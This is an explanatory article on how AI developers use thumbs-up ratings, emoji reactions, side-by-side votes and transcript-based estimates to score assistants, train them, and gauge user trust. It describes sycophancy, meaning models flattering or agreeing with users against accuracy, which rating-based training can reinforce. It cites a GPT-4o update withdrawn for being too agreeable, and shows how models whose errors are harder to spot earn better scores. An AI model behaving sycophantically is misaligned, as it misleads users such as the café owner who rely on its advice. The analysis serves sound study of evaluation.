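# User satisfaction ratings as a measure of trust and a training signal for AI models

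## What a user satisfaction rating is and where it is used

A user satisfaction rating records how satisfied a person was with an AI assistant's answer or with a whole conversation. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude gather these ratings from buttons, surveys and usage logs, and use them to evaluate and train their models.

A user tells an assistant that she plans to leave a salaried job and open a café, and that her savings would cover six months of rent. She asks whether the plan is sound. The assistant says it is, compliments the location and adds a checklist for the lease. She rates the answer by pressing the thumbs-up button under it.

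A user who gives a positive rating to a plan from an AI model may have checked the figures and found the answer correct. She may also have found it clear, or kind when she was nervous, or liked being told she was right. Or she may have got what she came for and pressed the button out of politeness as she left. The rating is the same in every case. She also gives it within a minute or so of reading, but whether the plan is sound will only become clear over the following year, when nobody will ask her to revise the rating.

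The developer receives more than the thumb. When a user of Claude's consumer products presses either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to its help page *Is my data used for model training?*. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a conversation that a user has rated may be used for training even if she has otherwise opted out. So the developer can read the café plan and the reply along with the rating, but not the user's reason for it.

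### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down, an emoji reaction, a survey score out of five, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. An implicit signal is behaviour that others interpret as a judgement, such as keeping a code edit the assistant proposed, rephrasing a question and asking it again, or coming back the next day. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training methods described below, also lists the time a user spends on a page and the closing of a tab. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and used webcams to estimate which part of an answer a reader was looking at.

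Developers want such traces because users seldom press the rating buttons, but someone has to interpret the traces. A closed tab, for example, may mean that the answer settled the matter or that the user gave up.

The user's next message is an especially rich source of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts these messages using a scheme from earlier work. One category is praise, and the other four are kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, says the answer was wrong, says it was wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something it left out. A message that only moves on to the next task counts as no feedback. Some messages fit more than one category, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which contains both praise and a complaint. The paper uses a fixed order of priority to give each of these a single label.

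Some feedback is hard to class as explicit or implicit. A typed complaint is deliberate, but researchers usually class it as implicit because the user addresses it to the assistant and files no rating, so a person or a program has to extract the judgement from the text. Usage also varies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes heart-emoji reactions as implicit signals, but they are explicit by the definition above, because the user has to hold down a finger on the message and pick the heart.

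### What the thumb might measure

A developer who treats the press of a rating button as a measurement has to decide what it measures. The most direct candidate is user satisfaction, meaning how content the user is with an answer or conversation, as she reports it or as someone infers it from her behaviour. Inferring satisfaction from a press requires few assumptions, but it can still be wrong because the user may press the button out of politeness or by accident.

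Answer quality is further removed from the rating. An answer about the café is good if the arithmetic is right and it covers the obvious risks, such as six months of rent being much less than six months of running costs. The user may be delighted with an answer that missed this, or unhappy with one that had nothing wrong with it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe, receives one, and then objects that it should be vegan. The complaint is sincere and useful for serving that user, but it reveals a requirement she had not mentioned. To separate such complaints from those about faults in the answer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. A complaint about the missing running costs would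 pass that test, but the complaint about the pasta would not.

Trust is a user's belief that a system is reliable and well-intentioned. Satisfaction concerns an answer the user has already received, while trust affects what the user will do with the next one. A person can enjoy an assistant's birthday poems but not trust it with her tax return. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, draws from philosophy and psychology the point that people trust someone for a particular task in a particular situation, and may not trust them in another.

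Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves its users' trust, whatever they think of it. For business advice, it depends on how the assistant would answer many people with different plans, including bad ones, so a single rating from a hopeful café owner is very little evidence of it. A survey question would not measure trustworthiness either. A user who ticks "this assistant is trustworthy" reports her own assessment, which *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls perceived trustworthiness and distinguishes from actual trustworthiness.

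Trust can also come from sources that have little to do with the model. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) notes that people may trust or distrust the company responsible for a system rather than the system itself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges a model by its interface will often be right. But her trust would not change if someone put a worse model behind the same interface, so it falls short of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's real reliability.

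A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can serve as a proxy for satisfaction, quality, trust or trustworthiness, and each use needs its own argument. Han and colleagues call their emoji reactions "practical proxies" for true satisfaction. They look for a signal that is plentiful, correlates with longer-term satisfaction, and is easy to read as positive or negative. Accuracy is not one of their criteria, and their system relies on separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

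### How a language model learns from scores

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions poorly. When Lambert prompts such a model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives the right name and then continues with unrelated web text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Developers turn the model into an assistant in a later phase called post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers, so that it learns the form of a reply, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

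*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of the method, which OpenAI used to build a model called InstructGPT. People ranked several answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score predicting how people would judge it. The language model then answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

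The last of these steps, reinforcement learning, uses no human labels. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts. Developers use a reward model because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a program that imitates it can score as many answers as training requires.

Suppose the model writes two replies to the café question, one that expresses approval of the plan and one that contains a question about what the café will cost to run. If the reward model scores the first 0.8 and the second 0.6, training makes approval more likely for this question and similar ones. Whether the café would survive its first winter doesn't affect the result, because the process doesn't include that information. Human preferences don't supply it either. Lambert notes that the answer people choose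 in a comparison is often just better than the alternatives shown, and every answer may be wrong.

The score can come from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight on each affects the resulting model. In mathematics and some programming tasks, a program can check the answer, so developers can reward correctness directly. No program can check the café plan that way, so training for such questions relies on judgements from people or from models that stand in for them.

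### Users and annotators

The judgements used to train InstructGPT came from annotators, people paid to judge answers under written guidelines. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. Lambert writes that the instructions for such work can be intricate, with priorities and corner cases spelled out.

A user rates in passing and without guidelines. She usually sees only one answer, and she decides for herself whether to rate it. She also has a stake in the answer, since it is about her café. Lambert raises a question he credits to John Schulman, who worked on the InstructGPT paper, about whether the person who rates the answers should be the same person who wrote the prompt. Someone who rates replies to her own question may favour the ones that side with her. A developer who employs annotators can assign the two roles to different people, though this is less convenient. When ordinary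 users rate the answers they receive, the same person fills both roles.

A user such as the café owner knows what she wanted from an answer, while an annotator has to guess. This is the best reason to listen to users. Han and colleagues argue that RLHF with annotators optimizes for preferences that researchers have defined, while the people who use the product have their own goals and values. Ouyang and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this when they wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

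A reward model can learn from either group. One trained to predict a user's reaction, such as the probability of a thumbs-up, is a user signal model.

### Evaluation and training

In evaluation, people use ratings to decide whether to release, keep or withdraw a model, without changing the model itself. A common method is the A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to two versions and compares their behaviour. Without random assignment, enthusiasts might choose the newer version and rate it generously for reasons unrelated to its answers. OpenAI describes running small A/B tests before a release and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If thousands of users are assigned to version B and it receives clearly more thumbs-up, the developer can conclude that the change of version caused the increase,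 but the test doesn't show why users pressed the button.

In training, ratings form part of the reward, often through a user signal model, and so change the answers the assistant writes.

The same rating can be used both to measure satisfaction and to train a model. Anthropic reserves the right to use feedback to analyse how well its services work and to train its models. By default, it does not train on business customers' chats, but according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?*, it may train on a conversation that a user rates with the thumbs button. The owners of an organisation's account can switch the button off. Han and colleagues use their user signal model to predict whether a new version will earn more hearts than the current one, and also as a reward in training. OpenAI also added thumbs data to the reward before its GPT-4o update of April 2025,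 which it withdrew within days because the model had become too agreeable.

### Sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters people to gain their favour. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word implies an insincere person with something to gain. It can also describe a language model's behaviour without settling whether there is a motive behind it. In this sense, sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else.

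*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier definitions of sycophancy that include both parts of that condition. Cotra's 2021 definition contrasts short-term happiness with long-term consequences, and a later one from Sharma and colleagues contrasts agreement with the truth.

A model can agree with a user without being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who says she believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that confirms this answer is sycophantic, but if she had said 6, the model could have agreed with her and been right. The paper treats exaggerated praise of the user as a separate behaviour that can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

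The café plan is harder to classify because there is no answer key. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) annotates each claim of this kind for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting. "Yes, the plan is sound" is good advice if the café's figures hold up and sycophantic if they don't, but the user may give it a thumbs-up in either case.

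Comparing two versions of an assistant by their user satisfaction ratings can make one look better because it flatters users more. Training on the ratings can make the assistant more likely to flatter later users.

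## How ratings become a score for answer quality

The developer combines many single ratings, such as the café owner's thumbs-up, into a score for the model, usually the percentage of ratings that are positive. Almost all answers receive no rating, and the score leaves them out.

### Who rates, and how often

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted the ratings that Google's programmers gave to a coding assistant built into their editor. Over nine weeks in the spring of 2025, 372 regular users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating. Nam and colleagues attributed this to low motivation, since a programmer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and press a button. Heart reactions are even rarer. Han and colleagues found them on about 0.1% of messages on Meta's general assistant,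 clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

The few ratings that users give are mostly positive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 ratings of Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% were thumbs-up. The monthly figure was lowest in December 2024, at 72.8%, and reached 83.7% in July and October 2025. The sample contains almost the same number of ratings from each full month, so the overall percentage is close to an average of the monthly figures. The rise may mean that Claude's answers improved, but it could also reflect a change in which users give ratings, a possibility that *Who's in Charge?* raises about other trends in the same data.

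Users seem less satisfied in what they type than in what they click. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each message that followed a reply, and it rated about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive. Those messages came from different users and a different product from Claude's, but the contrast also appears within a single product. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) compared clicks and text during one week of live use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Users gave more of their positive feedback by clicking and more of their negative feedback by typing. One reason may be that complaining in the chat can get the user a better answer, while clicking the thumbs-down usually can't.

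Satisfied users often give no sign of it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found praise in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that people tend to end the conversation once they have what they want. People who have given up also leave, so unrated answers include successes and failures in unknown proportions.

Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias. It arises when the people who answer a question would, on average, answer it differently from the people who don't. *Who's in Charge?* warns of this bias in Claude's ratings, because users may be more inclined to rate answers that were notably helpful or bad. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would make the percentage more precise but would not bring it closer to the opinion of all users.

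People who do rate may also be generous. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which a language model interviewed people about the assistants they had just tried. Participants were much more lenient in their ratings than in their interview answers, and the two correlated only weakly.

### Two models with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how much a score can differ from accuracy. Two models each give 10,000 answers, 80% of them correct. Users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the answers that seem fine and a thumbs-down to 6% of the answers in which they notice a flaw. They notice the flaws in half of Model A's incorrect answers and in none of Model B's.

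| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Flawed answers, flaw noticed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Flawed answers, flaw not noticed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers that seem fine | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Thumbs-up (2% of answers that seem fine) | 180 | 200 |
| Thumbs-down (6% of noticed flaws) | 60 | 0 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 75% | 100% |

Users who miss a mistake rate the answer as they would a correct one. Model B's mistakes are harder to spot, so it gets a perfect score and 20 more thumbs-up than Model A.

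Let x be the share of all answers in which a user notices a flaw. Thumbs-up then make up 0.02 × (1 − x) of all answers and thumbs-down 0.06 × x, and the positive share works out as

(1 − x) / (1 + 2x).

For Model A, x is 0.1, so the score is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. The model's accuracy affects the score only through x. A model that is wrong 10% of the time also has an x of 0.1 and a score of 75% if users catch every mistake. So does a model that is wrong half the time if users catch one mistake in five.

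The 2 in the formula comes from the assumption that an annoyed user is three times as likely to rate as a contented one. If both rated 2% of the time, Model A would receive 180 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down and score 90%, with no change to its answers. A developer could cause a similar shift by moving the thumbs-down button or adding a form that opens when a user clicks it. Estimating the share of flawed answers from the score requires both response rates and the share of flaws that users notice, and a log of ratings contains none of these.

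The example makes ratings look more reliable by assuming that correct answers never get a thumbs-down. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer may frustrate a user who doesn't understand it.

User ratings of Claude suggest that people mark down flaws they notice but not flaws they miss. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to find conversations in which the user had apparently formed a false belief because of the assistant, and others in which the user had acted on its advice and regretted it. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for the false beliefs and much lower for the regretted actions. The low share for regretted actions is partly built in, since the classifier looked for expressions of regret, but the high share for false beliefs isn't, and it is what one would expect if people rate what they have noticed.

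### Four biases in Meta's thumbs data

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained user signal models on several reactions, including the thumbs-up emoji, and found four biases that made those models unsuitable as a direct training target. Each bias also affects a score used only for evaluation.

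First, users often skipped the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and gave it later, when a concrete answer arrived. The question may have made the answer good, but only the answer gets the positive rating. A user signal model trained on this data therefore scores an immediate, long answer above a question about what the user needs. In the café conversation, it would score a reply that asks about running costs below a full set of instructions for opening the café.

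Ratings also cluster at the end of a conversation, when people say goodbye. The assistant's last message is often a thank-you or a wish for a good night, so these pleasantries become associated with approval in the data. Han and colleagues similarly observed that users often left hearts to end a conversation warmly.

The type of task also biases the score. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a good deal between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose that 90% of ratings in role-play are positive and 60% of those in image generation. If role-play supplies 70% of the ratings and image generation the rest, the overall score is 81%. If role-play's share falls to 30%, the score falls to 69%, even though users are as happy with each task as before. These differences also mean that a user signal model can predict the rating fairly well by recognising the type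 of task and ignoring the quality of the answer.

The last bias is carry-over from earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed the conversation so far is likely to approve of the next reply too, and an already irritated user may reject a good one. Nie and colleagues found that their models gave too much weight to the mood of the preceding turns and too little to the latest reply. The problem is worse when a developer treats a rating as a judgment of the whole conversation, as *Who's in Charge?* had to do, because nobody can tell which replies led to the rating.

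Nie and colleagues call their study small-scale and don't report how large each bias is. Their product is for entertainment and companionship, so goodbyes and role-play are more common than in a coding tool. But delay and carry-over could arise wherever a task takes several messages. The uneven ratios are the easiest to correct for, since a developer can compare models within each type of task. Correcting for the other three would require knowing which message each user had in mind when rating.

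### Comparing positive shares in an A/B test

The simplest score from an A/B test is each version's share of positive ratings. The two shares will differ somewhat by chance alone. For a share p based on n ratings, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Model A's 75% comes from 240 ratings, so its standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 69.5% to 80.5%.

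Detecting smaller differences takes many more ratings. If both versions have a positive share near 80%, measuring the difference to within one percentage point takes about 12,300 ratings for each version. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as at Google, each version has to produce about two million answers. The true requirement is higher because the ratings are not independent, since one enthusiastic user may supply many of them.

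Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but not the users who leave ratings, because the version a user receives affects whether she rates. In the two-model example, even a perfectly run A/B test would show 75% positive ratings for Model A and 100% for Model B, a statistically significant difference. Dividing by all answers instead of all ratings doesn't correct the comparison. Model B would still score better, with thumbs-up on 2% of its answers and no thumbs-down, while Model A would have thumbs-up on 1.8% and thumbs-down on 0.6%.

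Developers often report the result as a lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the old one's. When a signal is rare, a large lift can be a small absolute change. Han and colleagues increased hearts by 28% by training on them, but only about 0.1% of messages had received a heart before, so the increase was roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

Some teams avoid the problem of who chooses to rate by measuring how much people use a product instead. Nie and colleagues ran week-long A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one, and compared two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active. It includes everyone in the group, even users who never react to anything. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among active users. It can rise because casual users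 have left, though breadth would then fall. Neither measure distinguishes satisfied use from frustrated use, and someone may use an assistant more because it needed five attempts to get something right. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

### Side-by-side votes and the Bradley-Terry model

Asking people to choose between two answers solves part of this problem, because every voter has seen both. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses this method. A visitor types a question, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952.

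The model gives each competitor a single number, its rating R. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that follows Arena's method, uses for its own leaderboard, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that make the votes people cast most probable. With two models, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, its odds of winning are 64 to 36, or 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives a rating gap of 100 points.

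Now suppose that B wins 64 of 100 votes against a third model, C. C then lies 100 points below B and 200 below A, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in about 76 votes out of 100, even if nobody has compared the two. A leaderboard can therefore rank more than a hundred models even when voters have seldom compared many of the pairs. The method assumes that one number per model can account for all the results. If voters preferred C to A, perhaps because C is better at the kind of question on which A is weak, no set of three numbers could reproduce all the results, and the ratings would only approximate them.

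Only differences between ratings matter, so the scale has no natural zero, and *RSI Arena* sets the average at 1,000. A model rated 1,100 wins more votes than its current rivals do on average. The rating doesn't measure what share of its answers are right, and if every model improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Developers use the same formula to train reward models on human comparisons, but with a score for each answer instead of a fixed rating for each model.

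Comparing two answers side by side can help users notice some errors they would miss when rating a single answer thumbs up or down. If two models give different dates for the same event, the voter learns that at least one is wrong. She may not know which, though, and then she has to base her vote on something else.

Individual judgements of this kind are also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model that scored replies one at a time matched the choice of a randomly picked annotator 59.0% of the time before it was trained on these judgements, and between 58.9% and 60.2% afterwards, depending on the training data. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, an improvement that disagreement between annotators had hidden in the first comparison. Leaderboards deal with such noise by collecting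 many votes, which helps only if the errors are not all biased in the same direction.

Arena's voters also differ from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues compared Arena conversations with WildChat, a collection of logs from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. People come to Arena to test models, and their conversations are shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. The WildChat users' longer conversations and more complex instructions are closer to everyday work.

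### How style moves votes, and how leaderboards correct for it

Voters tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, as *RSI Arena* found in its own votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) measured the effect of formatting in 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French leaderboard. Bold text had the strongest association with winning (+19.3%), followed by headers (+9.9%), lists (+7.0%), emoji (+3.7%) and blocks of code (+0.5%). These are standardised effects from a fit that included all five features and their combinations. The features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The order of the answers made no difference, with the first model winning 49.94% of the decisive votes.

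To correct for such preferences, a leaderboard can add style to the Bradley-Terry model. *VisionArena* (2024), a leaderboard for models that answer questions about images, describes the method. For each vote, the analyst records how the two answers differ in length, number of headers and so on. The predicted log-odds of a win then become

(rating of A − rating of B) + (style weights × style differences),

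and the computer estimates the ratings and the weights together. Suppose that A leads B by 100 points and writes longer answers. If the fit attributes 50 of those points to length, A keeps a lead of 50, which means that it would be expected to win 57% of votes, not 64%, against an answer of equal length. Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

The weights are estimated from how style varies across votes. If a model that usually writes shorter answers wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes some of those wins to length. If one model's answers are always longer than another's by the same amount, votes between those two cannot be used to separate style from ability, and the estimate depends on votes involving other models.

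On Compar:IA, ratings with and without control for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, so the overall order barely changed, but the ratings of 87 of the 116 models changed by a statistically significant amount. Style can matter more for some tasks. On *VisionArena*, controlling for length and formatting strongly affected the ranking for image captions, the category in which voters were least likely to say that both answers were bad. Presentation can influence the vote more when most answers are acceptable.

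Style control corrects only for features that someone has measured. The version that *RSI Arena* takes from Arena measures an answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages, but not its tone. It therefore treats an answer that praises the café plan in two plain paragraphs the same as an equally long one that questions it in two plain paragraphs. There is some reason to think that tone affects reactions, at least outside leaderboards. Han and colleagues warn that their model for predicting hearts mostly captures positive tone and would overweight it if used alone.

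Arena rates web-search models separately and keeps votes on their answers out of its main text ranking. *RSI Arena* does the same because answers with sources differ in style from ordinary ones. Separate rankings keep cited answers from competing with uncited ones, but they don't show whether a citation supports the sentence it follows. A voter can find that out only by opening the cited page.

Controlling for length can also take away credit that an answer deserves. Voters may prefer a long answer that lists the café's rent, wages, insurance and stock to a short one that calls the plan sound, because the long one contains more of what the owner needs. The style weights describe an association in the votes, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of it comes from a preference for completeness rather than length.

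### Estimating satisfaction from the transcript

Another way to deal with the shortage of ratings is to have a language model read the whole conversation and estimate how satisfied the user was. Lin and colleagues at Microsoft developed an influential method of this kind, SPUR, which works in three steps.

GPT-4 first reads conversations that users have rated, along with the ratings, and names up to three things the user did in each that show satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these notes, batch by batch, into two lists of ten criteria, one for satisfaction (such as expressions of gratitude) and one for dissatisfaction (such as negative feedback). To rate a new conversation, GPT-4 gives each criterion 0 if it is absent, or 1 to 10 if it is present, based on its likely effect on the user's satisfaction. The estimate is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total.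 A conversation with 7 for gratitude, 4 for curious follow-up questions and 9 for negative feedback would score +2. The result includes reasons that a developer can check, unlike a bare percentage.

SPUR matched the user's rating in 78.4% of Bing Copilot conversations after learning from about 400 rated examples. Two older methods in the same comparison scored 69.5%, and their other statistics are what a program would get by giving every conversation the same label, so 78.4% is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4 with handwritten criteria reached 76.6%, so SPUR's learned criteria added about two points.

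Lin and colleagues also tried using an existing reward model to estimate satisfaction. It scored 34.6%, and they concluded that reward models cannot estimate satisfaction because they learn from people who were not part of the conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They tested only one reward model, and its figures again match those of a program that always gives the same label. A badly chosen cut-off between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" could therefore have produced the result.

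Later work has made the task harder. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) adds a neutral category. SPUR has none, so the paper counts SPUR scores near zero as neutral to include it in the comparison. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) tests how well methods estimate a particular user's satisfaction with a single turn, and one of its baselines is a SPUR-style prompt. *CAUSE* deals with assistants for tasks such as booking. The standard test sets contain far more satisfied users than dissatisfied ones, so a method can score well while missing most of the dissatisfied ones. To correct this, *CAUSE* uses language models to rewrite existing conversations so that the user's satisfaction changes.

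Detecting feedback is difficult even for human readers. In Nam and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand, and the automatic sentiment label matched their final judgement in 75% of cases. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the harder task of finding every piece of feedback in whole conversations, including rephrased requests. It found 36% of the feedback that human readers had marked, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Newer models may do better.

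Reading transcripts more accurately would still leave two problems. SPUR learns from users who clicked a rating, and a developer then applies it to users who didn't, so any difference between the two groups affects the estimate. Users also don't write about mistakes they never notice, so even a perfect reader of transcripts would rank Model B above Model A.

Satisfaction can even be a sign that the model answered badly. Liu and colleagues found that messages which led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, some users thanked the model for complying with a request it should have refused, and some in the Arena conversations used praise to encourage it to go further.

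### What users know that tests do not

Despite these faults, ratings reflect what each user wanted from an answer, while the people who write a fixed test have to decide in advance what a good answer is.

SPUR's lists show how much the causes of dissatisfaction vary between products. Inaccurate information caused a large part of the dissatisfaction on Bing Copilot. In conversations with a booking system, most dissatisfaction came from users having to do the searching themselves or settle for something they hadn't wanted. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Bing criteria with ones learned from the booking conversations, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new, and their accuracy measure rose by 20.8%.

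Live use also exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. Nie and colleagues found that their model sometimes replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. They collected training examples from such failures, and the error rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. The public benchmarks they used are mostly exam questions, mathematics and code, and probably would not have revealed the problem.

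Ratings also appear to reflect more than a passing mood. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. Users whose share of thumbs-up was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of staying, while the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These differences are small and don't show that the answers caused people to stay or leave. A stronger result is that, across ten versions of the assistant, the average score from a model trained on past hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend checking this score before a release, along with separate tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

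Complaints deserve more weight than silence, because a thumbs-down or an angry message shows that something went wrong for that user, while the lack of one shows very little. Nam and colleagues therefore present their sentiment scores mainly as a filter for finding the conversations worth reading among thousands. Their method produces more than 13 times as many candidates as the feedback buttons do, and a person can then read them to check whether the answer was at fault.

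## What satisfaction ratings say about trust

Developers also use satisfaction ratings to judge whether people trust an assistant. Trust concerns what a user is prepared to do with an answer, and a satisfaction rating doesn't record that. The café owner can be delighted with the assistant's view of her plan and still want an accountant to look at it before she signs the lease. If the share of positive ratings rises from 75% to 80% after an update, a product team may report that users now trust the assistant more. The team may be right, but the ratings alone don't show it.

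### How trust became a kind of satisfaction

Software engineers have classed trust as a part of satisfaction since at least 2011. That year's international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, lists satisfaction as one of five characteristics of a product in use and divides it into usefulness, trust, pleasure and comfort. It defines trust as the degree to which a user "has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended" (ISO/IEC, 2011). A companion standard on measurement lists measures of trust alongside those of usefulness and pleasure (ISO/IEC, 2016).

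This arrangement gives developers a reason to include trust in a satisfaction survey, but it doesn't mean that the overall score shows how much users trust the assistant. For example, a user who rates an assistant 2 out of 5 for trust and 5 for each of the other three parts gives it the same average, 4.25, as a user who rates it 5 for trust and 4 for each of the others.

The successor to this part of the standard, ISO/IEC (2023), separates trust from satisfaction. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, an online summary, satisfaction is now part of usability, while users' confidence comes under acceptability. The new standard calls this confidence "trustworthiness", though it is still the users' opinion and may be wrong. Guidance for AI has been slower to change. A document on evaluating AI systems, ISO/IEC (2024), still lists trust under satisfaction. A draft revision of the related quality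 model for AI, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), aligns it with the 2023 standard.

Companies have a more practical reason to use satisfaction as a measure of trust, since they already collect satisfaction data. The measures OpenAI names for its A/B tests don't include a question about trust, so anyone who wants a trust figure from such data has to infer it.

### What trust questionnaires ask

Researchers who study trust usually ask about it directly. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) lists all 12 items, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust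 the system". One of these seven, "I am familiar with the system", fits badly, since a person can know a system well and distrust it for that reason.

Several of the items concern the system's intentions, which a thumbs-up hardly measures, and none concerns whether the user liked an answer. The café owner could like the reply about her plan and still suspect that the assistant would have praised any plan.

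Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. To get a single score, a researcher reverses the five negative items, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and averages all 12. A user who gives every item a 6 scores 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone who has no opinion and gives every item a 4. The first user may have strong but mixed feelings if, for example, she relies on the assistant's arithmetic but doubts its praise.

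Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the single score is justified. They showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and had them fill in the questionnaire. The answers fit two separate scales acceptably, one for trust and one for distrust, but did not fit a single scale. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. The share of thumbs-up ratings has the same weakness as the single score, because a user with mixed feelings has to press one button or neither.

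*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) introduces a 16-item scale for people without technical expertise. The nine-item *Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS)*, listed in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, defines trust in the same words as the 2011 software standard but measures it separately from satisfaction. Long questionnaires interrupt the work being studied, so McGrath and colleagues also developed a three-item version of the Jian questionnaire.

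Many researchers write their own trust questions or reword existing ones to mention AI. Scharowski and colleagues warn against both practices because nobody has checked whether the new wording measures the same thing and other researchers can't compare the results. A developer who adds "Do you trust this assistant?" to a survey has the same problem, though even that question is closer to measuring trust than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is.

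### Reported trust, reliance and calibrated trust

A questionnaire measures reported trust, which is what users are willing to say about their own attitude. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer. Researchers can observe it by having people answer a question, showing them an AI system's recommendation, and counting how often they switch to it.

Trust makes reliance more likely, but each can occur without the other. The café owner might follow the assistant's checklist for the lease despite serious doubts, because the landlord wants an answer tomorrow. Or she might trust the assistant but ignore its advice on opening hours because her sister has offered to work evenings. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study that records only what people do hasn't measured trust.

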